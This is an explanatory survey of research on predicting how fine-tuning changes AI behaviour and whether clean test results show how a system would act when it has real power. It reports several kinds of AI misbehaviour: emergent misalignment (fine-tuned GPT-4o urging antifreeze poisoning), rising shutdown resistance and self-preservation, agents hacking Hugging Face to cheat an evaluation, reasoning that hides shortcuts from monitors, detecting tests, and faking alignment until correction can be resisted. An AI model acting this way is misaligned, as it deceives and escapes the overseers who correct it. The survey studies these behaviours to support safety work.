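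The models learned to write insecure code, as expected. But when the researchers asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o about other things, it wrote that AIs should rule the world, praised the Nazis and advised a user who was fed up with their husband to bake him muffins containing antifreeze. It gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a small selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

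Before publishing the emergent misalignment result, Evans and his colleagues tested how predictable it had been. They gave researchers who didn't know the result a long list of plausible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans, as Evans wrote in a post reproduced in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025). *On Emergent Misalignment* recounts that when people on Twitter said the result was obvious, Evans pointed them to the survey. The survey measured surprise, though, which isn't quite the same as a failed forecast. Someone could have expected the model to get generally worse and still have been surprised that it mentioned Hitler.

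In a talk two months later, *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) described comparisons that help narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code showed no misalignment, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a stated reason. The effect also differed from jailbreaking, because the model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests. When the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only after a particular trigger, its wider misbehaviour also appeared only after the trigger.

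Evans tentatively suggests that a well-meaning assistant would be unlikely to write such code without comment and a malicious one would be more likely to, so each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious. A model that was malicious only when programming would have earned the same score, but every example favoured malice and none rewarded the model for staying decent elsewhere. This explanation fits the comparisons well, but Evans offered it after seeing them, and he told Quanta that his team had no full explanation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as still contested.

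The size of the effect is also hard to predict, even now that the effect is known to exist. Quanta reports that training on bad medical or financial advice produced malicious answers 40% of the time, far more often than training on insecure code did. It also reports that a smaller version of GPT-4o showed no misalignment unless the researchers asked for code. The newer GPT-4.1 was worse than GPT-4o, according to Evans. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempt to reproduce the effect in 12 open-weight models, which found it consistently in only two, both among the largest tested.

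### Reading the training data

One way to forecast the side effects of training is to read the data and think about what it might teach a model. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can do this, using 64 small datasets of about 150 questions and answers each. Fine-tuning on each dataset was known to increase at least one of eight behaviours, which included resisting shutdown, threatening the user, acting distressed and talking as if it were the nineteenth century. One dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

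Twenty-five machine-learning researchers each read eight of these datasets, plus one with an obvious answer as an attention check, and chose which of the eight behaviours they thought training on each would produce. The 21 who passed the check made 168 predictions, of which 63% were right. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, was right 86% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many datasets made several of the behaviours more common and Ye and colleagues accepted any of them as correct.

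That scoring rule makes the results look better than they are. About 67% of the datasets made models more likely to resist shutdown, so a participant who gave that answer every time would have beaten the researchers' average. When GPT-5.6 Sol missed the behaviour a dataset was meant to produce, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which accounts for most of its other correct answers. If only the intended behaviour counts, random guessing would score 12.5%, the researchers scored 21% and the model scored 57%. The model evidently used information in the data that most people missed, but it still often got the main effect wrong.

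The researchers' score doesn't show how well people would do on ordinary training data, because Ye and colleagues deliberately included datasets with effects that are hard to foresee. The researchers scored 24 percentage points above chance on the datasets that AI models found easiest to predict, but only 5 points above chance on the hardest. They spent a median of only 2.6 minutes on each dataset, and a company checking its own data could spend much longer. Companies do miss such effects, however. Ye and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, which the company discovered only after releasing the model.

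Reading may also fail because the relevant pattern isn't visible in the text. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, studied harmless-looking datasets that change a model's preferences without mentioning them. GPT-4o found nothing when it read these datasets. The researchers then tried using the internal activity of the model they planned to train. They averaged this activity over the training examples, added the average to the untrained model's activity while it answered test questions, and treated the change in its answers as a forecast. These are their results for one model, Qwen3-14B:

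| Preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13% | 26% | 30% |
| The United Kingdom | 5% | 13% | 11% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9% | 22% | 98% |
| New York City | 76% | 83% | 3% |

The first two forecasts are good, the third has the right direction but is far too low, and the last has the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues also tried several strengths for the added activity and reported the best result, which someone making a real forecast couldn't do.

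The effects of fine-tuning can't be fully predicted from the fine-tuning data, because they also depend on what the model learned earlier. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports that training a model on documents can link two behaviours without visibly changing either, so that later fine-tuning on one also brings out the other. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on test questions before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards.

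### AlignmentForecastBench

The participants in Ye and colleagues' experiment knew that each dataset had caused at least one of the eight behaviours, but developers usually don't know whether a dataset will cause any problem. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this situation, AlignmentForecastBench. It has more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a given type of failure, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), clearly more common. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure.

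To find the answers, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models and gave each one 200 multiple-choice questions per failure, both before and after fine-tuning. In one question, a user thinks it would be bold and smart to put all their savings into high-risk investments. Three of the possible replies urge some caution, and the fourth calls the plan an excellent strategy. The researchers counted a failure as having increased only if the change was statistically significant and larger than the changes they saw after training the same model on harmless factual questions.

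Forecasters were tested on the five most capable models and on datasets held back from the rest of the benchmark. The main score was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case in which the failure increased than to a randomly chosen case in which it didn't, with ties counting as half. A forecaster who guesses scores 0.5, and one who always ranks the two cases correctly scores 1.

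Frontier models that simply read the question and some of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65, so the worst were no better than guessing. Models asked to forecast the effects of their own fine-tuning scored 0.448. Chen and colleagues also raised an open model's score from 0.553 to 0.682 by fine-tuning it on past questions and their answers.

The paper's best forecaster scored 0.801. It is called "decomposed" because it breaks the question into four signals and combines them with logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several numbers into a probability. For example, the question might be whether a model will become more deceptive after training on chats in which an assistant flatters business owners about bad plans.

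1. The *base rate* is how often deception increased in earlier fine-tuning runs on other models and datasets.
2. The *data-corruption reading* measures how consistently this dataset pushes a model towards deception. An AI auditor searches the dataset and writes a short report on its faults, and another AI reads the report and gives a score.
3. *Broad spillover* is the highest such score for any of the 16 failures. Here it would probably be the score for sycophancy.
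4. *Susceptibility* is how often the model already chooses the deceptive answer before fine-tuning.

The formula relies almost entirely on the third signal, which had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failures that increased. This fits with emergent misalignment, in which data that push strongly towards one kind of bad behaviour tend to increase others too. But it also means that the forecaster mainly measures how bad a dataset is overall, so its score may be weaker evidence that it can predict which failures will follow. The final test used only nine datasets. The researchers had put deliberate misbehaviour into five of them, so telling these from the other four would already have raised the score a lot.

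How the signals are combined matters if someone wants to act on the probabilities. When Chen and colleagues gave the four signals to GPT-5.6 Sol and had it make its own forecast, it ranked the cases nearly as well as the formula (0.785), but its probabilities were much less accurate. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, was 0.206, against 0.134 for the formula (lower is better). Failures increased in about 22% of the test cases, so forecasting 22% every time would have scored about 0.17.

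A frontier model did very well in one of these studies and very badly in the other, probably because the tasks were different. Choosing the most likely of eight behaviours only requires comparing them, whereas Chen and colleagues' question also requires estimating how large the effect will be. A reader can see which behaviour a dataset encourages without knowing whether the effect will be large enough to matter.

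### From one trait to another

Another approach is to measure the side effects of many training runs and look for regularities. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) chose 24 traits, including honesty, narcissism, power-seeking, cooperation and concern for animals. For each one, they trained a model to show more of that trait and measured how all the others changed. The results form a spillover matrix, a table with a row for each trait trained and a column for each trait measured.

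They define the spillover from trait $A$ to trait $B$ as

$$S(A \to B) = z_B(\text{model after training on } A) - z_B(\text{original model}),$$

where $z_B$ is the model's average score for $B$. An AI judge gives each answer a score from 0 to 100, and the researchers stretch the scale near both ends and divide by the standard deviation, so that they can compare changes in different traits. Spillover was typically about a quarter as large as the change in the trait they were training.

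The experiments used Qwen3.5-9B, the same model before post-training, and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B, with several ways of bringing out a trait. The table shows how well different forecasts predicted the spillover from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from 50 example answers. The figures are rank correlations between the forecasts and the results, where 1 means both are in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

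| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same training on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Telling the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Drift: the average effect of training on all the other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | about 0.35 |
| Training on neutral examples | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
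| The model's predictions about itself | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, from $B$ to $A$ | 0.18 |

The most accurate forecast came from running the same experiment on other models. Two of the three models are closely related, which may have improved the forecast, but there is other evidence that side effects carry over between models. Ye and colleagues found their datasets using one small model, and 72% of them increased the same behaviour in all five other models they tried. Among the most surprising datasets, 53% did.

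The score for drift is striking because that forecast ignores which trait the researchers were training. Many of the effects of fine-tuning seem to occur regardless of what the model is trained on. Qwen3.5-9B usually became more willing to claim to be sentient, refused fewer harmful requests and showed less concern for the user. These changes moved it towards the version before post-training (correlation 0.88), so Hunter and colleagues suggest that further training of almost any kind undoes some of the character its developers gave it. A developer can therefore predict some of the damage from fine-tuning without understanding the data.

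Other side effects were specific to the trait and hard to guess. Training a model to claim that it is sentient raised its self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations, the largest effect of a harmless trait on a dangerous one. Training it to be cooperative made it more willing to help harm someone (by 0.84) and more punitive (by 0.62). Training it to reason in terms of virtue made it more spiteful (by 0.56). All these effects appeared in all three models. Training a model to be dangerous and seeing which harmless traits rise works poorly as a way to find such links with supervised fine-tuning, because the score for reverse effects was low. It worked better with reinforcement learning, where the correlation was 0.56.

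The persona selection model is the view that training selects among human-like characters that a model already knows. Hunter and colleagues think, based on their matrix, that this view is partly right. Traits that go together in people also tended to move together in the models, and three groups of traits recurred in all three models and explained about half the variation. One contained narcissism, power-seeking, risk-taking and sycophancy. Another had kindness and care for the user at one end and punitiveness and spite at the other. The third contained honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics.

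Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the same trait had quite different side effects, with a correlation of only 0.42. This counts against the idea that training on a trait simply selects the kind of character who has it, because the training method then shouldn't matter much. Cooperation training also made models less agreeable and less caring, the opposite of what human psychology would suggest. A defender of the persona selection model could reply that 50 example answers reveal much more about the speaker than the one trait they are supposed to teach, so the two methods may select different characters. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that their examples never isolate a single trait. This reply reconciles the persona selection model with the results but makes it less useful for forecasting, because someone would have to know everything the examples imply about the speaker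 before they could predict the side effects.

The persona selection model explains emergent misalignment well, but this supports the model less than it might seem to. Ye and colleagues note that research on emergent misalignment helped to motivate the model, so emergent misalignment isn't an independent test of it.

### Values inside the network

Forecasting from other training runs takes a lot of compute if a developer wants to compare hundreds of possible lessons. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked for a method that needs less compute, based on how a model represents different values. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained four models on 49 of them separately, using two training methods. They then tested the models in scenarios where two values call for different actions.

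Let $a$ be how often the original model follows a given value in these scenarios, and $a'$ how often it does so after training on another value. The generalisation score is

$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a. \end{cases}$$

Suppose a model follows honesty in 60% of scenarios. If training on kindness raises this to 80%, the score is 0.5, because that closes half the gap to 100%. If it instead lowers this to 30%, the score is −0.5.

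The researchers tried to predict these generalisation scores from how similar the values were to each other. Similarity between written descriptions of the values had a correlation of only 0.05 with the scores, so two values can sound alike without training on one having much effect on the other. The best methods used the model's internal activity. One of them represented each value as the average difference in activity between answers that support the value and answers that oppose it. Similarity between these representations had a correlation of up to 0.45 with the scores.

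No method based on similarity could reach 1, because similarity is the same in both directions and generalisation isn't. For example, training on honesty may increase kindness more than training on kindness increases honesty. Liu and colleagues estimate a ceiling of about 0.89. Their best result is about half that, and the method needs no training on either value.

This fits the earlier kernel account, in which training on one situation changes behaviour in others that the network represents similarly. It also helps explain why careful reading is often not enough to predict the effects of training. A person who compares two values by their descriptions uses nearly the same information as the method that scored 0.05, though with much more background knowledge.

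### Misbehaviour on a line

The most precise regularity so far builds on accuracy on the line, the pattern in image classifiers mentioned earlier. In 2021 John Miller and colleagues compared many classifiers' accuracy on familiar data with their accuracy on data from a different source. After a mathematical adjustment, the results lay close to a straight line, even for classifiers with different designs and training. Once researchers have drawn the line for two kinds of data, they can estimate a new classifier's accuracy on the second kind from its accuracy on the first.

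Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a similar pattern in misbehaviour. They fine-tuned five open models to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on other subjects, such as cooking and home repairs. They also trained models to be sycophantic about law or medicine. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate of misbehaviour in the subject used for training and $p_{\text{out}}$ is the rate in another subject, then

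$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit function, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The intercept $\alpha$ sets the rate of misbehaviour elsewhere when the rate in training is 50%, and the slope $\beta$ sets how quickly the rate elsewhere rises as the rate in training rises.

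Suppose researchers have trained several models on unsafe medical advice and found $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = 0.6$ for home repairs (both figures are invented). A new model gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions, which converts to 1 on the formula's scale. The formula gives $-0.5 + 0.6 \times 1 = 0.1$, so the researchers should expect unsafe answers to about 54% of questions about home repairs. The last column shows the results for a slope ($\beta$) of 0.3.

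| Unsafe medical answers | Predicted unsafe repair answers, slope 0.6 | Predicted unsafe repair answers, slope 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 14% | 21% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 54% | 42% |
| 98% | 76% | 54% |

The real data fitted such lines very closely when Mukherjee and colleagues pooled all five models. $R^2$, a measure of fit that is 1 when every point lies on the line, was at least 0.9 for all 14 pairs of subjects in their main comparison, and 0.97 for medicine and home repairs. The close fit is probably partly due to the wide range of training strengths, from settings too weak to teach the model anything to settings that made it unsafe nearly all the time.

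A forecaster has to predict results for a model that wasn't used to fit the line. To test this, the researchers left out each of the five models in turn and predicted its results from a line fitted to the other four. The median $R^2$ was still 0.94 for sycophancy, but it fell to 0.67 for unsafe advice. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, it was below zero, so the predictions were worse than always guessing the left-out model's own average. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits. OLMo-3-7B was a particular exception, with a slope of 0.16 for unsafe advice that spread from extreme sports to medicine, while the other models' slopes were between 0.39 and 0.66.

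Changing ordinary training settings mostly moved models along the line without changing the line itself. A lower learning rate reduced unsafe advice about home repairs, but mainly because the model also learned less of the unsafe advice about medicine. A developer who wants a model to learn a narrow lesson thoroughly without it spreading would need to lower the line's slope instead.

Mukherjee and colleagues did this for unsafe advice by choosing which of the network's layers to train. A network processes its input through a sequence of layers, and they compared training only the first three with training only the last three. For medicine and home repairs, the slope was 0.63 for the first three and 0.37 for the last three. When they matched runs that had learned the lesson about equally well, the rate of unsafe answers elsewhere differed by only about 2 percentage points on average. But among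 runs with at least 50% unsafe answers in the training subject, training the last layers reduced unsafe answers elsewhere by a median of 28 points. In the table's invented figures, too, the lower slope helps only at high rates. Sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers they trained.

Nobody knows why the choice of layers matters. Research on activation steering, in which researchers change a model's internal activity directly instead of training it, may not explain it. When Mukherjee and colleagues steered a model at different layers, spread did not decline steadily with depth as it had in training. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering towards each of 67 behaviours affected the others, and could largely forecast the effects from the model's activity beforehand. Because steering and training differ in how spread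 varies with depth, similar forecasts may not work for training.

### Comparing the forecasts

These studies all concern the effects of training, but they predict different things and start from different information.

| What is being predicted | What the forecaster needs | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Which of eight behaviours a dataset produces | The dataset | 86% right for a frontier model and 63% for researchers (chance: 50%) |
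| Whether a given failure becomes clearly more common | The dataset, the untrained model and results from earlier training runs | AUROC of 0.801 (chance: 0.5) |
| How training on one trait changes another | The same training on other models | Rank correlation of 0.71 |
| How training on one value changes another | The model's internal activity on examples of both values | Rank correlation of 0.45 |
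| How often a trait appears in a new subject | Its rate in the training subject, measured after training, and a line fitted to other models | Median $R^2$ of 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy |

The last column mixes several scales, so it can't be used to rank the methods. The middle column is more informative. The line fits well, but using it requires training the model first and having already measured both subjects in other models. The spillover forecast requires repeating nearly the whole experiment on other models. Developers can often do this by trying a dataset on small models before using it on a large one, but the evidence on how much such trials help is mixed. In AlignmentForecastBench, reading the data with the four signals worked better than asking frontier models to forecast from the results of weaker models trained on the same data. Perhaps a yes-or-no answer leaves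 out too much information about the weaker models, or perhaps the stronger models respond differently to the same data.

All of this research uses small fine-tuning runs. Hunter and colleagues trained on 50 examples at a time, Ye and colleagues on about 150, Chen and colleagues on 1,000, and the other two groups on a few thousand. Companies train their models on far more data of many kinds, whose effects may strengthen or cancel one another. Even the small runs aren't fully repeatable. Ye and colleagues found that retraining on some of their datasets didn't produce the same side effect. Hunter and colleagues ran each experiment with only one random seed, so some of the spillover they measured may be due to chance.

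AI models also did most of the scoring, and the choice of judge can change the results a great deal. When Mukherjee and colleagues scored the same 547,156 answers with two sets of scoring instructions, one classified 25.4% of them as unsafe and the other 4.3%. The points still fell near straight lines under both, which suggests that patterns of spread are more reliable than the rates. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites a similar problem with measurements of emergent misalignment, which change substantially when researchers use a different judge or threshold. Chen and colleagues avoided a judge by using multiple-choice questions, but improvements on these may not carry over to longer conversations. When they used their forecasts to remove suspicious examples from a real dataset, models trained on the rest usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit was unclear in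 longer conversations with an automated auditor.

The forecasts also covered only the eight behaviours, 16 failures, 24 traits or 66 values that someone had listed beforehand. Truthful AI had no such list when it trained GPT-4o on insecure code. The team found the wider misalignment because the model rated its own alignment at only 40 out of 100, which made them curious enough to ask it about other things. To test whether forecasts could cover failures nobody has thought of, Chen and colleagues suggest leaving some types of failure out while building the forecaster, then checking whether its broad-spillover signal still flags datasets that cause them.

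## Whether evidence from tests carries over to dangerous situations

Researchers could check every fine-tuning forecast by training the model and testing it, but they can't do this for the forecasts that matter most, which concern situations where a system could cause irreversible harm. For example, a company can't find out whether its system would seize power by giving it the chance to do so.

In a September 2025 talk, Carlsmith used the term "dangerous input" for any situation in which an AI system has an option with a real chance of disempowering all of humanity. Every other situation is a safe input. Some inputs are safe because the system is too weak to take over, and others because a very capable system is still confined to a test environment. Developers can train and test on safe inputs as often as they like, but that system and every later one must then behave well on the first dangerous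 input it meets. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes".

He doesn't think this alone makes the problem hopeless. People can be confident that a friend won't shoot them, even if the friend has never held a gun. The first human landing on the Moon succeeded after engineers had tested and rehearsed as much of it as they could. But the engineers knew that physics would work the same way during the landing, and people who trust a friend know him and many other people. People disagree about whether anything comparable connects an AI system's behaviour in tests with what it would do with real power.

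### Whether today's systems are the right sample

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, an essay from late 2023, argues that evidence from today's AI systems has very little bearing on the risks from general intelligence. The classic arguments for AI risk concern systems that, like people, model the world, plan privately and choose actions for their consequences. The reassuring evidence comes from language models, and much of it consists of reasons to think that they don't do this. The essay accepts that evidence but concludes that language models must lack something that general intelligence requires, so studying them would reveal little about systems that have it.

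The main worry in the essay is a change that nobody recognises as important. A developer correctly concludes that current systems are safe and stops thinking about the question. Later she finds a small design change that removes a limit on what the systems can do. Her safety argument depended on that limit, but she still thinks of the new system as a language model with a minor improvement.

The essay also predicted that developers could make language models a thousand times larger with the training methods of the time without turning them into agents. Companies have since changed the methods, particularly by adding reinforcement learning on long tasks. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI testing body, describes systems that browse the internet, write and run code, collaborate with other agents and speed up AI research. A supporter of the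 essay could say this is the unnoticed change it warned about. But the change weakens the claim in the essay's title. Systems that plan and sometimes hide what they have done are much closer to those in the risk arguments, so tests of them should be more informative than tests of a 2023 chatbot.

Even in 2023, a commenter thought the phrase "nearly no data" in the essay's title was an overstatement. He agreed that the good behaviour of ordinary chatbots is little evidence about more powerful systems, but thought that careful experiments, such as deliberately creating a misaligned model and studying it, could provide much more. The author partly conceded the point about the title but maintained the central claim that later models need not share the limits on how current models think.

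### When trial and error stops working

Engineers make most things safe by watching them fail and changing the design. Mathematical guarantees for trial-and-error learning usually depend on the learner being able to recover from any mistake. Nobody could retrain an AI system after it had taken over the world, so there may be no chance to learn from the first failure of this kind.

The reader of Shah's essay who defended a very high probability of doom built a broader argument on this. The reader argued that very powerful systems will reshape the world, and that if developers can't correct them by trial and error, people will have little control over the result and disaster becomes the default. The argument doesn't require the systems to have goals or seek power. It doesn't require a sudden takeover either, because trial and error also fails when nobody can see that anything is wrong. For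 example, a system's economic advice might pass every check people know how to make and still do lasting damage.

Shah set this argument aside on the grounds that it didn't depend on how systems generalise, but it does seem to, in two ways. First, developers will use trial and error on safe inputs anyway, and whether that is enough depends on how many of their corrections still work on dangerous inputs. Second, a loss of control leads to disaster only if the systems behave badly once nobody can correct them, and optimists deny that they would. Still, pessimists who make this argument no longer have to say what goals the systems would have.

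Some failures will also be serious but recoverable. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) recounts how hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 while trying to work out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. People survived this and could study it, so in that sense trial and error still worked. But evaluations are supposed to be safe inputs, and this one led to an attack on another company, so developers don't fully control which of their tests are harmless.

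### What earlier systems show about later ones

Optimists can point out that advanced AI will have predecessors. Developers usually build each model with methods similar to those behind the last one, and they learn from its faults. Dung (2023) gives an example in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*. GPT-3 stated falsehoods confidently and produced offensive text, so OpenAI knew to expect both kinds of failure from ChatGPT, but it could not foresee which prompts would cause them.

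Dung, a philosopher, also uses current systems to draw conclusions about much more powerful ones. He compares ChatGPT with an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The agent's reward was the game's score, which came from hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle in one spot, repeatedly crashing into a wall and another boat, because this scored more than finishing the race. Dung argues that neither system failed through lack of ability. Steering round the course is easier than finding the exact movements that exploit the scoring. A language model often gives a better answer when the prompt is better, so it must already have been capable of that answer.

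He looks for features that such different systems share, because he assumes these are more likely to appear in future systems too. He concludes that misalignment is hard to predict and to fix, occurs under several training methods, and is the default unless developers work to prevent it. It also makes systems less useful, which gives companies a reason to deal with it. He thinks a more capable system should learn more accurately from human feedback, which would reduce some of ChatGPT's faults. But it would also be better at exploiting flaws in how it is scored, its work would be harder for people to judge, and it might understand its own situation well enough to act aligned until it could resist correction. On balance, he expects alignment to become harder as systems become more capable.

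So evidence from current systems can carry over without being reassuring. But Dung bases his conclusion that misalignment is the default mostly on two kinds of system, and he largely sets aside goal misgeneralisation. The CoastRunners agent pursued exactly what its designers had rewarded, so it illustrates a badly chosen reward but isn't evidence about whether a well-trained aim would persist in a new situation.

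Even when models improve gradually, evidence from one may not carry over to the next. A model only slightly more capable than the last may be the first to control something important, which could give it much more opportunity to cause harm. Patterns found in one generation of models may also not hold in the next. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports that most of the safety-relevant traits of Google's Gemini models seem to come from pre-training and supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. This surprised the researchers, who warn that it may not hold for other companies' models or for later versions of Gemini.

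### What a safe motive has to survive

Carlsmith's own account starts from motivations, by which he means the criteria a system uses to choose among its options. Safe motivations have to make a system reject the option of taking over once it really has that option. He divides the work into four steps:

1. Get the system to follow instructions sensibly on the safe inputs that developers can test.
2. Make sure that it isn't faking this good behaviour.
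3. Rule out every other reason why the behaviour might fail on dangerous inputs.
4. Give it instructions that forbid taking over.

He expects the last step to be the easiest, since killing people or sabotaging research is obviously bad and simple to forbid. He thinks the second step is probably the hardest, because almost no other science, even one that deals with something as dangerous as a nuclear plant, has to study something intelligent that is working against the study.

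The third step concerns generalisation most directly. Carlsmith imagines a system that never steals, but only because it is averse to breaking locks. It then encounters an electronic lock, which that aversion may not cover. Another system behaves well because of a false belief, as a person might out of fear of divine punishment, and stops when it learns the truth. He also mentions people who sincerely think they would never be corrupt as president, but become corrupt once in office. None of these systems or people is pretending beforehand, so a perfect lie detector would not reveal the problem.

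Carlsmith's most practical suggestion is never to make a system more capable while also giving it dangerous options. Developers should first raise its abilities while it is confined, study the new system in depth, and only then widen its access. In the invoice example, the company would test each new version on checked payments before letting it make unchecked ones, instead of upgrading a version that already controls the account. The system's abilities then stay the same when its access widens, but it still faces options it didn't have before. Developers can also rehearse the move to dangerous options by training a system on one set of harmless situations and seeing whether its behaviour carries over to a very different set. Carlsmith says he feels least sure about this move, and he suspects that some venture into the unknown is unavoidable.

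Another way to rely less on a system's motives is to have it stop and ask for help in unfamiliar situations. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tried this with CoinRun. Sophisticated methods of detecting unfamiliar inputs were bad at noticing that the coin had moved. A crude rule worked better, which was to ask for help after spending a long time on a level without finishing it. Moving the coin changes little on the screen, and a real opportunity to seize power might also look much like the system's ordinary work.

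Carlsmith hopes that testing could at least let people trust AI systems as much as they trust one another. Researchers can test an AI system in far more situations than a psychologist could arrange for a person, and can repeat the tests after every change in training. But that level of trust wouldn't be enough for him to give even a human the option of taking over the world. An office worker with access to the accounts has reasons besides honesty not to embezzle, including security checks and the threat of prison. AI systems will face such constraints too, but these will matter less as the systems become more powerful than the people who impose them.

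### Being watched as a distribution shift

One difference between tests and real opportunities to cause harm is that the system is supervised in tests. Supervision is a constant feature of training, because something always scores the system's behaviour, just as the coin in CoinRun's training levels was always at the end. An AI system that behaves well under supervision and badly without it has failed to generalise across a distribution shift, whether or not it meant to deceive anyone.

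Being watched can change what a network does only by changing its input. If a staged opportunity gave it exactly the same input as a real one, it would respond in the same way, apart from random variation, so the test would show how it would behave when the opportunity was real. But real opportunities may come with evidence that testers can't fake. Carlsmith's example is an input containing the factors of a number that would take enormous computing power to factorise. A system could behave well until it saw such evidence, which would make it "saferous" as Ebtekar and colleagues define the term.

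Current models can often tell when they are being tested, so it matters how much a clean result is worth. Suppose testers start with a 10% suspicion that a system would seize power if it could. They stage $n$ fake opportunities. A trustworthy system declines them all, and an untrustworthy one takes the bait only when it is fooled, which happens with probability $q$ in each test. If the tests are independent, the suspicion that remains after $n$ clean results is

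$$P(\text{untrustworthy} \mid n \text{ clean results}) = \frac{0.1\,(1-q)^n}{0.1\,(1-q)^n + 0.9}.$$

| Chance that a test fools the system | After 50 clean results | After 1,000 clean results |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8% | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 9.6% | 3.9% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% |

Fifty tests that sometimes convince a model the situation is real provide more evidence than a thousand that hardly ever do. Assuming the tests are independent is also generous, because a single giveaway could reveal that all of them are tests. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to. How reassuring that is depends on which row of the table the tests belong in.

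### When training hides the evidence

A test can also mislead because training has changed what the test measures. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. In the discussion of the 2023 essay, one commenter gave about a 15% chance that AI could automate research while still having to write down any serious planning. In that case, reading the reasoning would catch most scheming.

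In a small training run that was not part of any released model, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts also apply to what the model wrote while thinking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training. But signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring process, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before.

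If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. A developer who only counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement. Reading the reasoning still revealed nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts. Google could measure how misleading the reasoning had become because it could inspect the solutions. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as a reason Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

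### Looking inside the model

If behaviour in tests is uncertain evidence, researchers could study what happens inside the network to produce that behaviour, an approach called interpretability. A full account of a model's mechanisms might show whether it pays suppliers because the money is owed or because someone is checking, even if every invoice it has handled was checked.

Nobody has such an account of a large model, and two leading teams have stopped making it their main aim. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that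 models increasingly solve problems without writing down how, so their outputs and written reasoning may reveal less. Lindsey says Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models.

Translating a model's internal activity into words has proved easier than explaining it completely. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that trains one copy of a model to describe a piece of internal activity in ordinary language and another to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method helped to reveal cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Testers need to know about such cases to judge a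 test that finds no bad behaviour. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, however, so the researchers checked these findings by other methods.

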